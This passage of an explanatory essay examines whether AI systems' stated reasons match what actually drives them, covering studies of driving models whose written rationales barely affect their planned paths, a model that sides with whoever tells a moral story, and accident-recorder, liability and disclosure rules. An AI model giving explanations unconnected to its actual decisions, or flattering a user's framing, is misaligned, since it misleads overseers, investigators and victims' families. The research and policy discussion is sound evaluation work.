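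Making a model more consistent does not necessarily fix this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards that it gave to its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after. But when it heard the same conflict from each side, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (45.3% before training, 44.0% after). It also accepted the user's framing of the problem slightly more often (5.2% before, 7.5% after).

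People's moral judgements also vary with context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several influences that psychologists have found, including how the outcome is framed, how emotional the story is and how closely the people in it are related. Some of these may be morally relevant. For instance, many people think a father may save his own child before a stranger's. But the order in which two options appear can't affect which is right, so if a verdict depends on that order, no explanation that includes its real cause can justify it.

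### Driving models trained to explain themselves

Some experimental driving software writes a rationale before it moves the car. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short text such as "Nudge right to avoid construction barriers". A second network then uses the images, the motion and the text to plan the car's path for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, including 70 milliseconds to write the text. NVIDIA has tested the model in a car on city streets.

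The model learned to write these texts from about 700,000 video clips of human driving. People labelled some of the clips in two stages. They first watched two seconds of video and marked whatever might affect the driver. Then they watched the next six seconds, identified the driver's first decision and explained it using only what they had marked, so they could not cite something that had not yet happened. NVIDIA had other AI models, such as GPT-5, label most of the rest. The explanations came from onlookers rather than the drivers, so the model learned to give reasons for a manoeuvre that an observer would find sensible.

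Imitation alone did not make the text and the path agree. NVIDIA therefore trained the model further by reinforcement learning, with three rewards. For the first, another AI model compared the text with a reference explanation and graded it from 0 to 5. The second rewarded agreement between text and path. Software turned the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracted the intended manoeuvre from the text. The reward was 1 if the two matched in both speed and direction, and 0 if they didn't or if the software couldn't interpret the text. The third penalised the path for collisions, jerky motion and departures from what the human driver had done.

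NVIDIA reported these results for a small version of the model:

| Training | Grade for the text (0 to 5) | Agreement of text and path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Adding the reward for good text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Adding rewards for good text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Adding a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

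The second row shows why it is risky to judge a car by the quality of its explanations. Rewarding only the text made the explanations much better, but they matched the car's path less often. Rewarding agreement between the text and the path made them match more often again, though about one in six still didn't match in the final version.

The agreement score covers only what the car does, not why. "Slow down for the cyclist" and "slow down for the red light" both score 1 if the car slows. The grade for the text covers the reason, but it is based on how well that reason matches the onlooker's reference, not whatever produced the path.

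### Agreement without influence

A driving model's text can match the car's path without influencing it, because the model computes both from the same images. Similarly, a passenger who says "slowing for the lights" whenever the driver slows for them is nearly always right without controlling the car, because both people see the same lights. To find out whether the text influences the path, a tester has to change the text, keep the scene the same and check whether the path changes.

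Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded scenes and withheld different information from each. The full version received camera images and a written summary of the car's speed, past positions and route, and wrote out its reasoning before it planned a path. The table gives each version's planning scores over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the one a human driver took. For the closed-loop score, the car follows its planned path in a simulator where other road users don't react to it.

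| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the written reasoning or the images made no real difference, but removing the motion and route data made the planning far worse. The models had mostly learned to continue whatever the car was already doing.

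Song and colleagues also tampered with the reasoning of the full version. They replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model go on to plan a path. Its scores hardly changed, at 92.39 and 92.17. In another test, they took a version with extra reinforcement learning and mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path switched sides, but in every sample the researchers inspected, the text still correctly justified the original direction.

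A weaker form of evidence is how much attention the network paid to each kind of input while it produced the path. In the final layer, 27% of the attention went to the motion and route data, 19% to the written reasoning and under 2% to the images. The 19% share is not negligible, but attention doesn't show that the text changed anything.

In ordinary traffic, a car can usually get through three seconds by carrying on as before, so the study can't establish that written reasoning would have no effect on driving in an emergency. It does show that a model can earn excellent driving scores and write sensible explanations even when those explanations don't affect how it drives.

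Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that comparing separately trained models says nothing about whether a particular model follows its own text. (The objection applies to the comparison in the table, but not to the swapped decisions.) They took four finished models and edited the text that each had written. Sometimes they deleted it, and sometimes they rewrote it to call for a different manoeuvre. They also reworded it without changing its meaning, because a network may react to any new string of words. The effect of an edit is

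effect = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift in the path after rewording)

where the shift is the average distance between the old path and the new one. To give a sense of scale, they blanked the cameras as well. The last column counts only scenes in which the unedited text called for a move to the left or right.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the manoeuvre | Shift with cameras blanked | Path went to the side stated |
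|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few to judge |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path nearly always goes to the side stated in its text, but removing the text changes the path more than rewriting it to describe a different action. Changing the manoeuvre in Alpamayo-1.5's text shifts its path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras does. However, its unedited text gives the correct side less than half the time, which is no better than chance.

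The coin-toss result may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. The researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so a car that nudged right on a road bending left could be counted as going left. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested also lacked the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA had used to make text and path agree. But Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning and did no better on this measure.

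Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text shifts its path no more than a harmless rewording does, even though a different instruction can shift it by 0.64 metres. This is probably because the text usually calls for roughly what the car would have done anyway. The car with both a lane rule and a penalty for hitting cyclists presented the same problem of two sufficient causes. A deletion test alone would therefore suggest that the text has no influence, although contradicting the text shows that it has some. An investigator would need both tests before telling a family whether the stated reason mattered.

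Other studies using different methods have reported compatible results. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also found that ORION's text agrees well with its driving but does not affect it, while Alpamayo-1.5's text agrees poorly but does affect it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that removing the text slightly improved planning in Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, but slightly worsened it in OneVL. When the researchers increased the randomness of the two Alpamayo models' word choice, agreement between text and action fell faster than driving quality.

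*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a result that looks more favourable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the text changed as when it didn't. They did not edit the text itself, though, so a disturbance large enough to change the text may have changed the path directly. The finding could still help monitor a car as it drives, because a change or mismatch in the text might indicate a problem even if the text has no influence on the path.

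### Taking the stated reason out of the picture

A driving model's stated reason can also be a cyclist who did not affect its decision. To test for this, Manalu and colleagues erased the object given as the reason, along with its shadow and reflections, from the camera images and ran the model again. This test is very similar to emptying the left lane in the invented case.

The new text never cited the erased object, which is encouraging because it means the models were not simply repeating stock phrases. But the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the path stayed almost the same. Someone who read only the two texts would have concluded that the truck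 determined the car's direction.

An investigator therefore has to run the counterfactual test by changing the scene and looking at the path the model plans. The model's answer to "would you have stopped?" is only one more stated rationale. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models about street scenes in which some things affected the car, some might have begun to affect it and others were irrelevant. At a junction, these might be a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a parked car. The questions included whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not tend to plan more accurate paths. When given a changed fact and asked for a new path, most models either overreacted or planned much the same path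 as before.

### People invent reasons too

Human drivers are not especially good at identifying their own reasons. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when asked directly whether position might have mattered. Turpin's models behaved much like the shoppers when they favoured option (A) but wrote arguments about the subject of the question.

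Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from common ideas about what makes people act, without directly observing the cause. Their evidence was that people's accounts of their own reasons often matched outsiders' guesses. Alpamayo-R1 learned to explain driving from outsiders' guesses, so its explanations would have much the same weakness even if it imitated those guesses perfectly.

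People will also defend moral positions they never took. In an experiment published in 2012 by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people marked on a form how far they agreed with various moral statements. A concealed strip of paper then reversed two of the statements without changing the marks. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail to fight crime now appeared to agree that they should be permitted to. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked.

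These experiments show that a fluent and sincere moral argument may have had nothing to do with the choice it defends, but not that people always invent their reasons. The shoppers were comparing identical stockings, so they had no real difference to report, and some of Hall's participants noticed the trick. A driver who says she braked because a child ran out is usually right, and other people know enough about drivers to find her account believable. They have much less experience with driving models, which can respond to a mirrored motion history or a change of wording in ways no driver would.

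### Whether this is a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics often demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. We accept a judge's reasons in everyday terms, such as what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, even though we can't inspect her brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of the same kind, based on Dennett's intentional stance, should generally be enough for algorithms, and that insisting on the inner workings sets an unrealistically high standard.

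Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in "Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency" that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. They applied their argument to automated transport, among other things.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that a useful explanation need not describe every number in a network. But Dennett's intentional stance is useful only where it predicts behaviour, and the presence of words like "because" in a system's written rationale doesn't show that the rationale predicts what the system will do.

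Checking a car's rationale against its behaviour holds the machine to no higher standard than investigators apply to people after a death. In Tempe, for example, the NTSB checked Rafaela Vasquez's account against data and video.

The case for a higher standard is stronger where a better test exists. Engineers can rerun driving software in nearly the same situation with the cyclist removed, often many times in an afternoon, but nobody can do that with a human driver and the same memories. It would be strange to ignore that evidence just because people can't supply it. False explanations from software could also do more harm, because a manufacturer may install the same model in thousands of cars and the real cause of a death could remain uncorrected in all of them. A driver who misreports her reasons misleads people about one crash.

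## What vehicles must record and who may question the record

Rerunning a car's decision requires a record of the scene and a copy of the software, and investigators depend on lawmakers and manufacturers for both. The Molly problem, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and there are no witnesses, is used to find out what people expect the record to contain. ADA Innovation Lab, a British company, and the Technical University of Munich devised the case as an alternative to trolley problems, and a group on automated driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) put it to the public. According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the case omits details on purpose so that people will think about the many ways such a collision could happen.

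In an online questionnaire, the group asked what the car's software should be able to recall afterwards. The questions covered whether and when it had detected Molly, whether it had recognised her as a person, when it had judged that it might hit her, and what it had done to prevent that.

Sebastian Krügel, Matthias Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, who all took part in the group, also surveyed people about how a car should behave after a crash. They asked about stopping, calling the police and recording the scene, three actions they drew from the duties that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic gives drivers after an accident. The great majority of respondents thought that automated cars should do all three and believed that they would. Cars at the time could not fully do so, and the law may not have required it. Respondents judged a collision morally worse if the car lacked these abilities, even when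 this made no difference to the victim. They were more willing to say they wanted the equipment than to pay for it, which the researchers took as a sign that regulators might have to require it.

The researchers drew the odd conclusion from this that if people's preferences count and a car can't detect every collision, its software should penalise manoeuvres that might lead to an undetected one. A car choosing between two people could then steer towards the one it was more likely to detect hitting. That choice would be very hard to defend to the person's family, and the researchers mention it mainly as an argument for detecting collisions as completely as possible.

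A car's ordinary event data recorder may fail to save data about a collision that kills a pedestrian. Under UN Regulation 160, it saves its data if, for example, an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. In the invented case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, the car hits the pedestrian at 39 km/h. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and he weighs 75 kg, the impact slows the car by less than 2 km/h, and hard braking slows it by only about 4 km/h more in that time. The recorder might therefore save nothing about his death, unless the car has something like a bonnet that springs up to protect pedestrians, which would also trigger the recorder.

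The items in the questionnaire all belong to the causal trace. From them, Molly's parents would learn whether the software had recognised a child and when it had braked, but not why it had braked rather than steered. The ITU group came closer to that question when it applied a European Commission expert group's advice to the case. It wrote that the developer would need to show how it had determined the car's behaviour around pedestrians. It also asked whether an uncertain car could or should have stopped and handed control to a remote operator. Neither point can be settled from a recorder in the car, because the answers depend on decisions people made before the trip.

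In 2022 the group published a specification for its data protocol. ITU (2022) describes the protocol as the minimum data needed to analyse afterwards how safely road users interacted, including in near misses. It concentrates on what the driving system did and what followed, so an analyst could judge the driving without examining the software, much as a police officer judges a human driver. The group could only advise, and its protocol does not appear to have become binding. The recorder that new vehicle rules require came from another part of the UN.

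### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for all kinds of robots in their 2017 paper "The Case for an Ethical Black Box". They took the idea from aircraft flight recorders, which have helped investigators explain crashes for decades. Their box would continuously record what a robot sensed and did, along with relevant parts of its internal state. They called it ethical because they thought that nobody could hold people to account for a robot's accident without knowing how and why it happened. The box would make no moral judgements. They also stressed that an investigation is a human process of discovery and argument, in which witnesses and experts matter as well as data, as they did in Tempe.

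Winfield later chaired the working group for IEEE 7001, the engineers' association's voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard has separate scales for users, the wider public, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. A delivery robot could therefore score highly for users and badly for investigators. At level 3 on the user scale, a user can ask the system for a short explanation of what it has just done. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in another situation.

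Those two levels match the questions relatives and investigators ask after a death, but a high score would show only that the system offers explanations, not that they are faithful.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and Canada, while UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global framework for automation levels 3 to 5, from cars that sometimes hand the driving back to a person to cars that can drive anywhere.

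UN News (2026) expected the new regulation to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a member may decline to do so if it gives its reasons in writing.

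The rules contain few fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft global regulation, which says the system's driving must not cause a collision. When the system cannot avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's rule in Tempe, which kept the car from braking hard only to make a crash less severe, would almost certainly have broken that requirement. But the draft sets no numbers, and it is hard to apply to the pedestrian and the cyclist. Steering left would arguably cause a collision with someone who had been in no danger, which favours staying in the lane. But if staying in the lane would kill one person and steering left would only break another's leg, the duty to reduce severity seems to favour steering.

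Manufacturers have to support their systems with a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews. For the car in the invented case, one claim might be that braking hard in its lane injures fewer people than swerving. The argument might be that a swerving car hits people who could not expect it, and the evidence might be 50,000 simulated emergencies with each policy. The safety case is the nearest thing in the rules to a justification. The manufacturer writes it before anyone is hurt, so nobody can tailor it to a particular death. Other engineers can also challenge the argument and the evidence separately.

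However, a manufacturer's safety case could include excellent evidence about how often its cars hit people without discussing whom they hit when they can't avoid everybody. An authority could ask for that discussion, but the requirements that Sidley quotes mention only the severity of a collision.

The case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules allow different definitions of that driver. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance asking each manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a summary on a website that follows vehicle rule-making, says that a manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or define careful behaviour directly. Waymo's modelled attentive driver is one such reference driver. A manufacturer that must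 commit in writing before approval can't switch after a crash to a driver that makes its system look better, though it might choose such a driver at the start. The guidance as a whole is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for a vote.

Bennett Jones also reports that a system may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning as it drives. This makes reruns easier, because the software in the car at the time of the crash should match a version the manufacturer has on file.

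Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises a draft that requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use after approval and to report critical and significant occurrences. These reports could show whether a trade-off that looked reasonable in simulation works on the road.

### What the recorder keeps

Under the rules, the recorder is a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists two kinds of data. The recorder always keeps time-stamped entries for events such as someone switching the system on or off, the car leaving the conditions its makers designed it for, and the system falling back to a safer state. When triggered by an event such as a collision, it also saves a series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data.

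In April 2026, the drafters added a firm requirement that the recorder save images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the images must cover the period from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. A May amendment to the global regulation, also reported by GlobalAutoRegs, has the same interval.

Images are valuable because they don't depend on what the software registered. If the software misclassifies a reflection in a shop window as a cyclist, every other entry in the record might be consistent with a cyclist in the left lane, but a person looking at the images could see at once that the lane was empty.

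A seven-second recording would have covered the Tempe crash from the moment radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. In Santa Monica, a car at a steady 17 mph would have travelled about 53 metres in seven seconds, so the images would probably have shown much of the queue outside the school. NHTSA still asked Waymo for 30 seconds of video to learn how the car had approached the school. In Austin, the Waymo car's decision to go past a stopped school bus was plainly dangerous, but the car touched no one, so a recorder that saves images only after a collision would have kept none of the scene.

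The table sets some questions about a fatal collision against the kinds of data on those lists.

| Question | Data that could help |
|---|---|
| Was the software driving? | Time-stamped entries for switching on and off |
| Could anyone have seen the pedestrian? | Images |
| When did the car slow down, and by how much? | Measurements of its motion |
| Did the software detect her, and as what? | Sensor information, if it is detailed enough |
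| Which other paths did the planner consider? | None |
| What injuries did it predict on each path? | None |
| Why did it prefer one path to another? | None, though the safety case may discuss the policy |

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes the recorder's job similarly. The data help answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", and let a regulator compare the response with the one it expected. They also help settle who is liable, since in Great Britain the company behind an automated system, rather than the person in the car, is responsible for how it drives.

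An investigator could combine the record with other evidence to find an operative reason, for instance by running the same software in a simulation of the scene. But an exact rerun needs everything the software received, and seven seconds of pictures are probably too little. Uber gave the NTSB far more than this after the Tempe crash, so a company that saved only what the rules require could comply fully and still leave investigators with less than the NTSB had.

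Recording the rejected paths and their predicted injuries would be fairly easy for a planner like the one from Munich, which computes them anyway. It would be much harder for a network that turns images directly into a path without computing alternatives. Requiring a list of alternatives from every car might lead manufacturers to write software that produces one after the decision. This is a decent reason for the UN rules not to prescribe the contents of a decision log, but it would still make sense to require planners that compare options to save the comparison.

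GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed exploring explainability as a basis for finding the root causes of failures, and that this could lead to amendments to Regulation 185. Engineers can fix a root cause, so even a rule of that kind might not require anyone to defend a choice between two people.

### Explanations before approval

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, which also contains the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, already requires manufacturers to explain their fully automated vehicles before selling them in the European Union. They must list every input the system uses, describe how each variable affects its behaviour, explain the system's safety concept and provide evidence of how it was validated.

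For conventional code, a description of each variable and its effects would be very useful after a crash. Uber's documents would have had to state that changing an object's class erased its tracking history. An engineer at the approval authority might then have asked what happened when the class kept changing.

The requirement is much less informative for a network that works from camera images, where no single variable stands for a cyclist. A manufacturer can truthfully state that the images affect the steering, but readers would learn almost nothing about how the car responds to a cyclist. A more useful account would describe the effects of things in the scene, such as a cyclist's distance or a child's height, and support each description with tests that change only that thing.

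Such descriptions are also general. They can state that a person in the next lane makes the car less likely to steer that way, but not whether that is why the car stayed in its lane in a particular crash. After a death, they are mainly useful as predictions to test with a rerun. If the car is described as staying out of occupied lanes, but it still doesn't change lanes when the next one is empty, either the description was wrong or something else kept the car in its lane.

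### Who may ask, and what for

Several kinds of official can demand a car's records after a death, and what they look for depends on their purpose. The NTSB investigates to prevent future crashes. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it lets them join its fact-finding because it often needs their engineers to interpret the data, but claimants and their lawyers cannot join. US law bars the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages but allows the facts its staff collected, so a family that sues has to build its own argument about the cause.

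Aviation has had this separation for much longer. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame. It also restricts other uses of cockpit recordings and witness statements, unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. The idea is that a pilot who fears prosecution will say less, and what she leaves out may lead to more deaths. The same argument applies to engineers who notice a fault in their code. It applies poorly to a data recorder, which records the same things whoever reads them later, although a company worried about lawsuits can still choose to record less.

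The UK followed the same model for roads in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Their role is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. A separate part of the act makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result. The government plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

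A defect regulator such as NHTSA investigates whether a type of car has a defect. It can demand documents and answers from the manufacturer and press for a recall, as happened with Waymo over school buses. It treats one death as evidence about the whole fleet, so it might close its inquiry because a rule saves lives overall, even if it produced a terrible result in a particular crash.

Civil and criminal courts can examine a single death in great detail, but only as far as they need to decide whether someone must pay compensation or is guilty of a crime. A guilty plea like Rafaela Vasquez's can end a criminal case before a jury hears the evidence.

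None of these bodies has the task of telling the relatives why the car hit him rather than the cyclist. An inquest in England and Wales probably comes closest. The coroner must establish how the person died, and relatives may question witnesses, presumably including an engineer from the manufacturer. But the coroner's findings must not appear to decide anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability, so an inquest could explain the braking without judging whether it was acceptable.

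### Disclosure and presumed defects

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give relatives in the EU a stronger way to obtain a manufacturer's records. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already sold by then stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took every care, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The ITU group asked what people expected of the car that hit Molly partly because expectations help determine whether a product is defective.

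Suppose the pedestrian's widow sues the carmaker. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the planner's log and its tests of the lane rule, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court may also require the company to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The company can ask the court to protect its trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees the files. It can also ask for relevant evidence that the widow holds.

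She would normally have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the death. The court will presume a defect if

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence,
- she shows that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the death, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

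The directive gives companies a reason to keep more than the UN rules require. A carmaker that can show by a rerun that its car braked as early as possible, and for the stated reason, has a strong defence. One that saved nothing will find it harder to rebut a presumption against it. But the widow could also use a log to prove her case, and some companies may worry more about that.

The presumption about safety requirements could lead to a dispute over the EU requirement that bans cars from weighing personal characteristics. If she proves that the car gave extra weight to younger people, it has broken that requirement. The company could reply that the ban is meant to ensure equal treatment, not to prevent collisions. Her lawyers would answer that the weighting decided whom the car hit, so the ban was meant to protect people like her husband from this kind of harm.

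But a presumption lets a court decide a case without an explanation. The carmaker can refuse to disclose its files, lose, and pay. The widow is compensated but still doesn't know why the car stayed in its lane, and the company's other cars may have the same fault. Where an explanation matters as much as money, regulators need their own power to obtain it.

### Two Teslas that stopped on the freeway

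Two deaths in the United States show how little a published record can contain. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) recounts that a truck clipped the car and pushed it into a second truck, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup ran into the back of another Model 3, which had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. That driver died too.

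The cars had driver assistance, which a human must supervise, not automated driving systems, so the new UN recorder rules would not have covered them. US carmakers must still report certain crashes to NHTSA if such assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026), published by the news site Electrek, matched the Arizona crash to one of Tesla's reports. Tesla had listed the assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph, in clear weather on an ordinary stretch of road. Early news coverage had not mentioned driver assistance.

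Tesla blacked out the crash description, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area in the public versions of both reports as confidential business information. The remaining facts don't establish why each car stopped. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* gives two possibilities. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which drivers call phantom braking. Or the system may have stopped the car because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and no longer responded.

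These would call for quite different judgements. Phantom braking would be an error of perception, like the imaginary cyclist in the shop window, and nobody would defend it as a choice. Stopping for an unresponsive driver would be a policy, and the people who wrote it would have to explain why the car should stop in a live lane at night rather than slow down with its hazard lights on and try to reach the shoulder. They might have a good answer, perhaps that changing lanes without a driver's supervision is even more dangerous. The description of the crash might show which kind of case each was. The software version matters too, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether later cars behave the same way.

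Secrecy can also hurt the company. "Verified Engaged" doesn't show that the assistance caused the crash, even though it sounds damning. In another case, a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If the freeway records would similarly clear Tesla's software, the redactions keep the public from seeing that.

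NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so the secrecy affects relatives, researchers and other road users more than the regulator. In 2026 NHTSA asked to continue its crash reporting in a streamlined form for three more years. TechRadar notes that the agency is investigating how Tesla reports crashes of this kind.

Europe has a similar problem with approvals. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system under a UN regulation on driver assistance. Popa reports that the authority then kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, with an EU-wide vote on the system due in October. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for the Dutch approval, though it may be sound.

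### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A detailed account of how a planner handles difficult scenes could save a competitor years of work. It could also help someone attack the cars, for example by showing which sign patterns confuse a camera. Cabin video and location data can reveal a great deal about the dead and about bystanders. The draft guidance for the UN recorder requires data to be retrievable through a publicly standardised interface, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that data-protection rules may limit access to some of it, such as when the system was switched on and off.

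People may also misread partial records. A company's first description of a crash may be wrong, and even the NTSB's early account of Uber's emergency braking was incomplete. Newspapers seldom give a correction as much space as the accusation. Engineers may also write more frankly if they know only investigators will read their notes.

These arguments for secrecy are strong for source code, trained networks and cabin video. They are weak for a software version, which Tesla shows to owners on the car's screen, and for a field that mainly shows whether the car was where its makers intended it to drive. A crash description may contain both secrets and harmless facts, and a company can black out only the secrets. Waymo generally leaves the descriptions in its crash reports readable, which suggests that a company can publish them and stay in business.

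A court or regulator can still use secret software as evidence by letting independent experts examine it under an order not to reveal it. The experts could rerun the emergency, answer the relatives' question in a few sentences and publish the tests they used. In the Tesla cases, they would need to tell the families only whether the car stopped for a phantom obstacle or for an unresponsive driver, and how they knew.
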